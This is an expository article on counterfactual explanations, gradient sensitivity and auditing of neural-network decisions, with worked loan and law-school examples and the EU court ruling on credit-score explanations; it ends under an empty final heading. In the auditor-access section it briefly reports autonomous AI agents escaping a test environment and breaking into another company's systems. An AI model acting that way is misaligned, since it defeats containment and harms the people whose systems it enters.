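# Counterfactual explanations and sensitivity analysis of neural network decisions

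## Counterfactuals, gradients and decision boundaries

A counterfactual explanation states that an automated decision would have been different had certain values been different, with everything else held fixed. For example, a bank might tell a customer that its model refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which proposed such statements as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's internal workings. Sensitivity analysis, the older technique, measures how strongly a model's output responds to a slight change in one input, weight or training example.

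Researchers and auditors apply both techniques to neural networks, whose calculations are too many and too interdependent for a person to follow. Auditors are outsiders who examine a model on behalf of a regulator, a court or the public to find out why it decided as it did. How much they can learn from the results depends on some simple geometry, most of which can be shown with a two-input model.

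### A loan model with two inputs

A neural network is a function of its inputs, which describe the case at hand, and its weights, which are set by training on past examples. In the standard design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, passes the sum through a simple curve (the activation function) and sends the output to the next layer (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, *NeuralSens*, 2020). The last layer produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

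The toy model here has a single unit and no constant:

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt

The bank refuses the loan if the score is negative and approves it otherwise. Both inputs are in standardised units, so an income of 1 means one standard deviation above the average applicant. Someone with income 1 and debt 3 scores 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the bank refuses the loan. The decision switches at the decision boundary, the line where debt equals twice income.

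The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes. One more unit of income adds 2 to the score and one more unit of debt subtracts 1, so the gradient is (2, −1). These are the weights, and they are the same for every applicant. In a network with many layers, the gradient differs from one input to the next, and a computer finds it by multiplying derivatives layer by layer (the chain rule). Pizarroso and colleagues warn that without standardised inputs, the derivatives may reflect only the scale of each variable. If one standard deviation of income were £10,000 and the bank recorded income in pounds, the first entry would drop from 2 to 0.0002, but the decisions would stay the same.

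The smallest change that would have got the refused applicant the loan follows the gradient, because the score rises fastest in that direction and so reaches the decision boundary in the shortest distance. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the step as −f(x)∇f/‖∇f‖², where f(x) is the score, ∇f the gradient and ‖∇f‖² the sum of its squared entries. For this applicant, the step is (1/5) × (2, −1), which raises income by 0.4 and lowers debt by 0.2. The new score is 2.8 − 2.8 = 0, and the length of the step is √(0.16 + 0.04) = 1/√5, about 0.447.

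That answer assumes Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change alters only the input that affects the score most per unit, which is income. Raising income by 0.5 and leaving debt alone gives a sum of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the Euclidean solution.

| Change | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute changes | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
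| Income +0.4, debt −0.2 | **0.447** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Income +0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Income +⅓, debt −⅓ | 0.471 | 0.667 | **0.333** |
| Debt −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change in every row brings the score to exactly zero. The first three are each the smallest change under one measure (in bold), and the fourth is the smallest for anyone who cannot raise their income. One refusal therefore has several correct "smallest changes", and the choice of distance determines which input the refusal is attributed to. Even under a fixed distance, the closest counterfactual need not be unique, as Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. In this example, if the two weights were equal in size, every way of splitting the change between income and debt would tie on the summed measure.

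The counterfactual in the second row leaves debt unchanged, even though debt clearly affects this model's output. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that a feature is irrelevant because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Wachter and colleagues make this point about protected attributes such as race, though they note that a counterfactual that does change the attribute is evidence that the decision depended on it.

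### What makes a counterfactual a good one

A proposed change is valid if it actually flips the model's decision. Many search methods balance flipping the decision against keeping the distance small, so they can stop before the decision flips. In the formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues derive for one such method, a distance penalty of 1 shrinks the step in the toy example to (2, −1)/6. The score rises only to −1/6, so the bank still refuses.

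Minimality is how close the proposed change comes to the smallest one that flips the decision, under a stated distance. Freiesleben has a good argument for caring about it. Suppose an applicant receives a counterfactual that raises her salary and changes her gender, when the raise alone would have been enough. The combined change does flip the decision, but it makes gender look like a reason for the refusal even though the model ignored it.

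A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few inputs. The summed measure tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, whereas Euclidean distance squares each change, so several small changes give a shorter distance than one large change with the same total. Wachter and colleagues prefer the summed measure because people find a change to one or two facts easier to understand.

A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input could occur in the real data. If the high earners in the bank's records all carry large mortgages, then "more income and less debt" may describe nobody. Wachter and colleagues hold that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is. A search restricted to realistic applicants will often have to go further than the nearest point on the boundary, making the change larger than the minimum needed to alter the decision.

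### Where the gradient and the flip disagree

In the toy model the gradient leads straight to the boundary. In real networks it may not, and a small alteration shows why. Suppose income stops helping once it reaches 1:

score = 2 × min(income, 1) − debt

A single ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can produce this cap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 is what raised the output to 1. Engineers call a unit saturated when it is in its flat range.

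An approved applicant with income 1.2 and debt 1 has a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The gradient at that point is (0, −1), because the score doesn't start to drop until income has fallen by 0.2. A fall in income of just over 0.7 would lose the loan, and the shortest route to the boundary is to lower income by 0.56 and raise debt by 0.28, a step of about 0.63. Extrapolating from the gradient would wrongly suggest that income is irrelevant and that losing the loan takes a full unit of added debt.

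The error can also go the other way. An applicant with income 0.9 and debt 3 scores −1.2, and the gradient for income is 2, so 0.6 more income would appear to be enough. But the cap takes effect after an increase of 0.1. The score then stays at −1, so no increase in income can get this person a loan.

Multiplying the gradient by the input is a popular fix, but it does not help here because a zero gradient still gives zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) makes this objection. Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiply by the difference between the two. With the average applicant (0, 0) as the baseline, the approved applicant's income gets a credit of +2 and debt gets −1, which add up to the score of 1. This answer is sensible,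 but it depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with income 1 and debt 0, income gets no credit because the whole path lies on the flat stretch.

### Gradient sensitivity, for one case and for many

Pizarroso and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s computed partial derivatives of trained networks over whole datasets, partly to find inputs they could remove. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient to explain a single decision and noted that it vanishes where the model's output is flat. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to photographs, using one backward pass through the network to produce a "saliency map" of the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey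 the dozens of variants that followed and conclude that none is free of assumptions.

Local and global sensitivity can differ considerably. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates one iris species, versicolor, from two others, setosa and virginica. Petal size matters throughout, but a setosa is distinguished from versicolor by its smaller petals and a virginica by its larger ones. Averaging the two gradients would therefore partly cancel them out.

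Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, avoid the cancellation by squaring the derivatives before averaging. They trained a network on 25,000 credit-card customers, each described by 23 inputs, and ranked the inputs by this global measure in half a second. A smaller network restricted to the top ten or so had a test error of 18.5%, against 18.7% for the original, so the inputs with low sensitivity were dispensable for prediction. However, their percentages for single cases and for the whole model are not directly comparable. For a single case they use squared derivatives, which in the toy loan model gives income 80% and debt 20%. Their global formula takes a square root at the end and gives 67% and 33%, even though the model's gradient is the same everywhere.

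### The model and the world

The statement "Had the form shown an income 0.5 higher, the model would have approved the loan" describes only the model's behavior, and anyone who can run the model can check it. It can be true even if earning more would not get the applicant the loan. Suppose the better-paid job requires a car, and the applicant buys it on credit, which adds 0.5 to debt. The score is then 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the bank refuses again. The model's arithmetic also doesn't show whether people with higher incomes repay more reliably.

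Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition needs no knowledge of what causes what outside the model, which largely explains why the method is so easy to apply. Still, it is easy to read counterfactual explanations causally, and this reading has a precedent in philosophy. David Lewis judged statements of the form "if S had been the case, Q would have been" by the closest possible world in which S holds, and he used them to analyse causation. Freiesleben thinks the connection to causality gives counterfactual explanations most of their force. Gradients can also be mistaken for causal effects. Sarpong and Commey observe that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

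### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for the closest input that the model puts in a different class, which is the same optimisation problem as searching for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk and colleagues work out when a counterfactual search and two well-known attacks return the same point. For the refused loan applicant, the DeepFool attack would compute a change of exactly +0.4 in income and −0.2 in debt.

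Yet a person can make some use of the loan answer, but not of a list of altered pixels. Wachter and colleagues attribute this to the attackers' choice of distance measure, which spreads tiny changes over many pixels, and to the altered images lying slightly outside the range of real ones. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons, because attackers have fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel and some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They say the difference lies in what the inputs mean, since an applicant understands income but nobody can interpret the brightness of one pixel.

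Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals differently, requiring only the former to be misclassified. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3. This works well as a definition, but Browne and Swift's account seems better at explaining why only some changes that flip a classification help people understand it, provided we allow that meaning can come from several inputs together. For example, anyone can recognize an added pen stroke, though it consists of pixels. A change that people can't interpret still reveals something about the model, since it shows that the decision boundary passes very near this particular photograph.

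### What an auditor can see

All of this assumes that the auditor can make the necessary measurements. If she sees only the decisions, she can submit altered applications and see which ones pass. Ten queries, each halving the remaining interval, would locate the refused applicant's income threshold to within about 0.001. If she also sees the scores, three queries recover the gradient of the toy model, though a network with a million inputs would need a million and one. If she has the weights, she can compute the gradient directly and also ask which changes to the weights would have flipped the decision. To investigate why debt has a weight of −1, she needs the training data.

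*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls these levels black-box (queries and answers), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (everything inside the model, including gradients and weights) and outside-the-box (training data, code and documentation). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as white-box. Because the labels vary between papers, an audit report should list what the auditor had access to.

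*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum access an audit needs and argues that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the answers come from the model, run on the input the auditor sent. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input, and trained detectors to spot the swap. Detectors given only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, whatever their size and however many queries they had. Access to the raw score improved detection by 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

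The same experimenters found that for a different task, estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, access to the internals hardly mattered but more queries did. They used small classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so the exact figures will not carry over to a bank's model or a chatbot. The pattern makes sense, though, because a gap between groups is visible in the outputs, while swapped answers are designed not to be.

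Outsiders seldom get to choose their level of access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators of the most capable models often have black-box access and days rather than weeks to work, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Goyal and colleagues describe a more restricted investigation, which followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

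## A law-school grade predictor: finding the smallest input change

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that predicts the first-year grades of American law students. It has three inputs: a student's earlier grade average, score on the law-school entrance test (the LSAT), and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. It outputs a grade on a scale where 0 is the average. Fairness researchers often use this dataset because models trained on it tend to be biased against black students, so there was a known bias for the counterfactuals to reveal.

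The network has two hidden layers of 20 units each and 521 weights, including the constants. (The paper gives 941, the count for three hidden layers.) The network is tiny by current standards, but it still has far too many weights for anyone to work out the reason for a decision by reading them.

### The search

Training adjusts a network's weights while the data stay fixed. The 2017 method does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. For a student x and a target prediction y′, it looks for the input x′ that minimises

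λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises moving away from the real student's inputs, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

The refused loan applicant from the toy model shows why λ has to grow. With squared Euclidean distance and a target of 0, the best x′ has a score of −1/(5λ + 1). That is −1/6 when λ is 1, about −0.02 when λ is 10 and about −0.002 when λ is 100, so the score approaches the boundary without reaching it. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the prediction is close enough to the target. Some later papers attach λ to the distance term instead, as *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) does when it restates the formula, and raising λ then has the opposite effect.

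The optimiser is Adam, a standard training algorithm that follows the gradient downhill. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small move makes the total worse even though a better answer exists further away. Starting from several random points and keeping the best result usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change.

### One student, three distances

For one black student in the paper, with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28.0, the model predicts −0.77, well below average. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0, and got a different answer with each distance measure.

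| Distance | Race free to take any value | Race restricted to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean, raw units | grades 3.5, test 28.1, race −0.3 | grades 5.3, test 28.9, white |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | grades 3.5, test 39.8, race 0.4 | grades 3.4, test 33.4, white |
| Sum of absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | grades 3.3, test 34.4, race 0.1 | grades 3.3, test 33.5, white |

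A race value of −0.3 doesn't correspond to any real person. The optimiser varied race like any other number, and moving it past 0, the code for white, raised the prediction with only a small change to the input. To prevent this, the experimenters ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input.

With raw units, that answer was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The raw distance counts a point of grade average the same as a point on the test, even though a point of grade average is a much larger change. Raising the grade average by 2.0 and the test score by 0.9 therefore gives a squared distance of 2.0² + 0.9² = 4.81, while raising the test score alone by 5.5, as in the bottom row, gives 30.25. Under the same setting, the answers for two other students had grade averages of −1.6 and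 8.4.

Scaling each input by how much it varies across students fixes this. The grade average then hardly moves and the test score does most of the work. The last row goes further by using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a value from the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For test scores of 30, 34, 37, 40 and 60, the median is 37, the distances from it are 7, 3, 0, 3 and 23, and the MAD, the median of those distances, is 3. If the 60 were mistyped as 600, the MAD would still be 3, but the standard deviation would be more than 20 times as large. But the MAD of a yes-or-no input is zero whenever more than half the people share a value, so such inputs need another scale.

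The summed distance is also meant to leave most inputs unchanged. The student's grade average does stay at 3.3, but the table gives only one decimal place, so a small change could be hidden. In *FlowCF*, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) ran a library version of the 2017 method on six datasets and found that it changed every numerical input in every case. Gradient descent makes many of the changes small but not exactly zero, so a program that turns the result into a sentence needs a rule for which changes are too small to mention.

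### What the change of race shows

The last answer means that the prediction would be average if the student were white and had a test score of 33.5. The explanation for the other black student in the paper has the same form, with a test score of 35.8. The explanations for the three white students include only the test score.

The same network produced all five explanations. An auditor who saw only those for the white students would find no mention of race, although the model uses it. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that changes race is evidence that the model depends on race, but explanations without such a change don't rule this out.

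The first half of that rule relies on minimality. If the search had stopped at a larger change than necessary, it might have altered race for no reason, as with the applicant's gender in Freiesleben's example. This is easy to check by running the model on a black student with grades of 3.3 and a test score of 33.5. If the prediction is still below 0, race matters for this student; if it is 0, the change of race was unnecessary. The two searches with race fixed would also show how many extra test points a black student needs under the model.

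Even a confirmed dependence has been shown for only one student. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias, but the two can be combined. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) computed counterfactuals for a whole dataset and counted what changed. A flip point is an input on the decision boundary, where the model gives both classes the same score. They look for the closest flip point by minimising the distance from the original input subject to that condition, so they don't need λ.

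The model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Among people predicted or recorded to be in the lower income group, counting how many counterfactuals switch female to male and how many switch male to female is more informative than looking at any single case.

The closest flip point changed female to male for 11% of this group and male to female for only 0.2%, so being male counted as an advantage in the model.

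The individual cases are harder to interpret. For one white person with a high income, the closest flip point found changed race to Asian or Pacific Islander, but it also changed the type of employer, the kind of marriage, the working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary say that the influence of race here should be questioned. They also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their flip points are the closest ones, so the change in race may not have been needed to change the prediction. Their method can search with race held constant, and comparing the two distances would help show how much race mattered.

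The distance to the boundary can also help identify mistakes. On a breast-cancer dataset, the cases their network got wrong lay on average 0.022 from the boundary, compared with 0.103 for the cases it got right. The network's confidence was at least 97.4% for every mistake.

### Inputs that move together

The 2017 method changes each input as if it were unrelated to the others. Wachter and colleagues knew this and gave reasons for it. Counterfactuals can help people check their records for mistakes, and a mistyped test score doesn't alter anything else on the form. The researchers also thought an accurate causal model would be very hard to build, and even harder to explain to a lay person. Their second test case, a model of diabetes risk, had inputs including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and few people could say exactly how these affect one another. The researchers accepted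 that a causal model might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

Counterfactuals can cause problems when people treat them as advice. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. Changing one input at a time, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. The $25,000 raise in the counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

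Advice can also fail altogether, as it did for the applicant who needed to buy a car on credit to take the better-paid job.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the inputs it describes only if the inputs a person changes have no effect on the others. They propose searching over actions instead. For each possible action, their method infers the person's background circumstances from the current data, makes the change, recalculates everything that depends on it and runs the predictor. This requires a complete causal model with no hidden common causes, which Wachter and colleagues thought nobody would have.

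I find the objection decisive against using raw counterfactuals for recourse, meaning steps a person can take to get a better decision.

It matters much less in an audit. "A salary of $100,000 and an unchanged balance would have passed" is true of the bank's rule even if no one could bring it about. The law student's case has a similar limit. Changing the race entry shows how the model uses that entry, but if race had also affected the student's schooling, and through it the test score, the counterfactual would miss that effect.

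### Several answers, and answers that resemble real people

A single counterfactual leaves out most of what a decision depended on. Wachter and colleagues suggested showing people several, each found from a different random start. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) tested this in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* and found that the restarts often produced duplicates or failed to flip the decision. Their method, DiCE, searches for all the counterfactuals at once and favors sets whose members differ from one another.

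The reward is the determinant of a matrix of similarities, where two counterfactuals at distance s have similarity 1/(1 + s). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, so most of the reward comes from moving the counterfactuals slightly apart. DiCE also stops trying to raise the model's confidence in the new class once that confidence is moderate. It then restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays flipped.

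On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid and distinct, even when the experimenters asked for ten, but they lay further from the original person. This trade-off is often worthwhile for an auditor, because a protected attribute has more chances to appear in a varied set of answers. For a model that predicted reoffending to decide on bail, one defendant's set included both a less serious charge and being white. DiCE can still suggest impossible changes, such as getting a higher degree while becoming younger, so Mothilal and colleagues use known causal rules to filter them out.

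*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) prevents fractional categories, such as a race of −0.3, without running a separate search for every value. It writes the permitted values into the problem as constraints and solves it with integer programming. Mothilal and colleagues note that this approach works for linear models, so it would not cover the grade predictor, which is a neural network.

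FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, ensures that its counterfactuals are plausible by choosing them from real data. They argue that the closest counterfactual may not resemble any real person, and that even a realistic one may be unattainable. For example, telling a low-skilled applicant to double their salary is little use if people only reach that salary by acquiring skills first.

FACE treats every person in the dataset as a point and links those who are close together. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by a penalty that is larger where there are fewer data points. The experiments use the negative logarithm of the density as the penalty, so a link of length 1 has a weight of 0.7 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the chain of links with the lowest total weight to someone whom the model confidently puts in the desired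 class. The paper's evidence is mostly visual. It shows paths through an artificial dataset and a handwritten 0 that turns into an 8 by way of other zeros.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that the memory needed to compare every person with every other grows with the square of the number of people, so its experiments used only a fraction of the data. For the 32,561 people in the census training set, a full table of comparisons would have about a billion entries.

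Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend removing links that represent impossible changes, such as those between people of different sex. This makes sense for advice, but it is a drawback for auditors because FACE can then never return a counterfactual in which sex changes. If the law student's search had excluded changes of race in the same way, it would have returned only a higher test score.

### An exact search

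For a neural network, none of these methods can prove that it has found the smallest change. *PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) provides this proof for networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit is off when it outputs zero and on otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and the inputs that share that pattern form a region with flat sides.

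The loan model with capped income has two such regions, one on each side of the cap. For the approved applicant with income 1.2 and debt 1, the nearest refusal is at distance 1 in the region above the cap and 0.63 in the region below it, so the smallest change is the one that leads to the region below the cap.

PICE does this for every region. It cuts each one along the decision boundary, keeps the pieces on the desired side, finds the closest point in each piece and returns the closest of all. This point is provably the nearest counterfactual. The regions cover every possible input, so the nearest counterfactual must be in one of them. Each piece is convex, meaning that it has no dents, so the distance to it has a single minimum that a standard solver can find. There are finitely many pieces, so PICE can compare all their minima to find the smallest overall.

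The number of regions makes the search difficult. Villani and colleagues tested networks with three layers of seven units, which have 2²¹, or about two million, on-off patterns. Most are impossible, and the algorithm saves time by discarding every pattern that begins with an impossible combination. On the census data it still took about 64 seconds, compared with 0.3 for the 2017 method. But its counterfactuals were on average 0.064 from the original, compared with 0.687 for the 2017 method. The comparison favours PICE somewhat, since it uses Euclidean distance and Wachter and colleagues preferred the summed measure. Even so, the tenfold gap suggests that auditors should check claims that a counterfactual is the closest one.

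The grade predictor would be small enough for an exact search if its units were ReLUs. With race fixed, only two inputs remain, and the first layer's 20 units would each draw a line across the plane of those inputs, dividing it into at most 211 pieces. The second layer could divide each piece into at most 211 more, for at most 44,521 regions in total. One search for each value of race would show whether the student's nearest counterfactual really includes a change of race.

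Exactness also has drawbacks. The proof treats every input as a continuous number, so the answers again contain fractional categories, and rounding them loses the guarantee. The answers also lie exactly on the decision boundary. When Villani and colleagues shifted them slightly at random, only about half still flipped the decision. Moving the answers a little further in the same direction raised this to over 98%, but the changes were then no longer the smallest possible.

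### Which methods do best now

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, including one on law-school admissions, and found that none was best overall. Among methods that explain individual classifications, DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest inputs. CADEX and the 2017 method produced counterfactuals closest to the original input, though these sometimes fell where there was little real data. PPCEF and CCHVAE combined near-perfect validity with high plausibility. Both learn what realistic data look like, PPCEF by estimating how likely each input is and CCHVAE by searching a compressed version of the data.

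PPCEF's plausibility result deserves some caution because two of the benchmark's authors helped develop the method, and the benchmark measured plausibility with the same kind of density model that PPCEF uses in its search. But the tension between closeness and plausibility is well supported. *PAR* (2026) also found that more plausible counterfactuals tended to lie further from the original input.

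For models that predict a number, as the grade predictor does, the 2017 method did better than the only other method the benchmark tested. It was about nine times faster, and its answers were much more plausible.

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi published a newer comparison of seven methods in October 2026, using 1,000 cases from each of six datasets. The table below shows the averages for five of the methods. The last column gives the average change per numerical input, in standard deviations.

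| Method | Valid | Categories changed | Numerical inputs changed | Average numerical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 86% | none | 100% | 1.11 |
| DiCE | **100%** | **15%** | 89% | 0.96 |
| CCHVAE | 90% | 20% | 100% | 0.76 |
| DiCoFlex | **100%** | 41% | 95% | 0.82 |
| FlowCF | 94% | 39% | **29%** | **0.23** |

FlowCF, the paper's own method, learns in advance how to move people from one class to the other. A second network then switches each input's change on or off, and an input whose change is off keeps exactly its original value. FlowCF therefore leaves most numerical inputs unchanged, while the other methods make many of the changes small but not zero. However, it changes far more categorical inputs than DiCE does, so its explanations are not simpler in every respect.

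FlowCF also produces its answers without querying the model it is explaining. It uses a copy trained to imitate that model, and 16% of its answers on a dataset of credit-card defaults failed to flip the real model's decision. An auditor can catch these failures by running each answer through the real model, which takes one query. The same check works for any other method, so it takes little effort to try several and keep the closest valid answer.

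## A refused phone contract in Vienna: what a court accepts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had rated her credit as too poor. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how the company had arrived at that rating. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in her position have a right to an explanation, and that a statement much like a counterfactual could be an acceptable one.

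The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A scoring company may have to provide this information, as may the business that turns the customer away. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss legal site CDBF, explains that under an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), the scoring company itself makes an automated decision when it runs a credit check.

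Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't let her understand her score. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment, on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to specify what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

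- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the rest.

"Equal weighting" explains little about an individual decision. Suppose a company awards up to 100 points each for age, time at the current address and district, averages them and accepts anyone who reaches 65. An applicant with 80, 70 and 30 points averages 60 and is rejected. Although the factors have equal weight, her district lowers her score the most, and she would have been accepted with a district worth 45 points. The expert's list would show this. The intervals matter too, because if every district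 in a band earns 30 points, moving within that band would not change her score.

### From a recital to a right

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions such a right only in Recital 71, part of its preamble. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that no binding right existed, because recitals are not law and Article 22 only protects people from certain decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman thought the right did exist, while Selbst and Powles thought the GDPR's various rights, taken together, required explanations in practice. Wachter and Mittelstadt later wrote the counterfactual paper with Russell, presenting counterfactuals as a protection that went further than the GDPR.

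The Court of Justice came closest to Selbst and Powles's view. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the information they get under Article 15 must be good enough to let them contest it. The court used the recital to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, and found in it "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result (paragraph 57).

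Under paragraphs 58 to 61, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used, however complex the model is. It cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself, although an auditor could learn more from it than from any summary.

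Only paragraph 62 resembles a counterfactual. In it, the Court held that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have altered the result. CDBF calls this a good method and refers readers to the 2017 counterfactual paper. However, the judgment doesn't use the word "counterfactual", and its wording would also fit a sensitivity, since both tell the applicant how a variation in her data affects the result. In the invented example, "a district worth 45 points would have been enough" is a counterfactual, and "each extra point for your district adds a third of a point to your score" is a sensitivity.

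Paragraph 62 allows the Vienna court to accept a counterfactual as an explanation but does not require it to. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and the national court settles the dispute (Court of Justice press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A single counterfactual might also not satisfy paragraph 61. If the company mentioned only the district, the applicant would not learn that her age had been used, so the company would probably have to add a list of the data it used.

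### What the customer can check

The counterfactual about the district is true but leaves most of the model undisclosed. It fits both the averaging model and a model that ignores age and time at the address and refuses everyone whose district is worth less than 45 points. An applicant with 100 points for age, 100 for time at the address and 30 for the district would pass under the first model, with an average of about 77, and fail under the second. The refused applicant cannot tell which model was used.

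CK couldn't query the model, so she would have had to trust that any counterfactual came from the model that had turned her down. Her only check was to compare an explanation with the decision, and the explanation she received gave her reason for distrust. According to the Vienna court, the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing. Yet the actual profile had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

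The Court of Justice held that if the company had failed to give CK the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could demand it under her right of access. The company also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had reported to her on the basis of "equal weighting". Because the duty to explain concerns the procedure "actually applied", a counterfactual from a simplified copy of a model should count only if it also holds for the real model.

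The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice did not recognise a separate right to verify an explanation. Another part of Article 15 lets CK check that her personal data are correct.

A company that believes an explanation would expose its trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

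This arrangement could make an audit possible. With the formula and CK's values, an authority could recompute her score and test any counterfactual the company had offered. With the list of other people's scores and data, it could check whether the company applied the same formula to everyone. But the ruling doesn't oblige the authority to run these tests, and the person may see only part of the material.

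### The AI Act, the GDPR and American credit law

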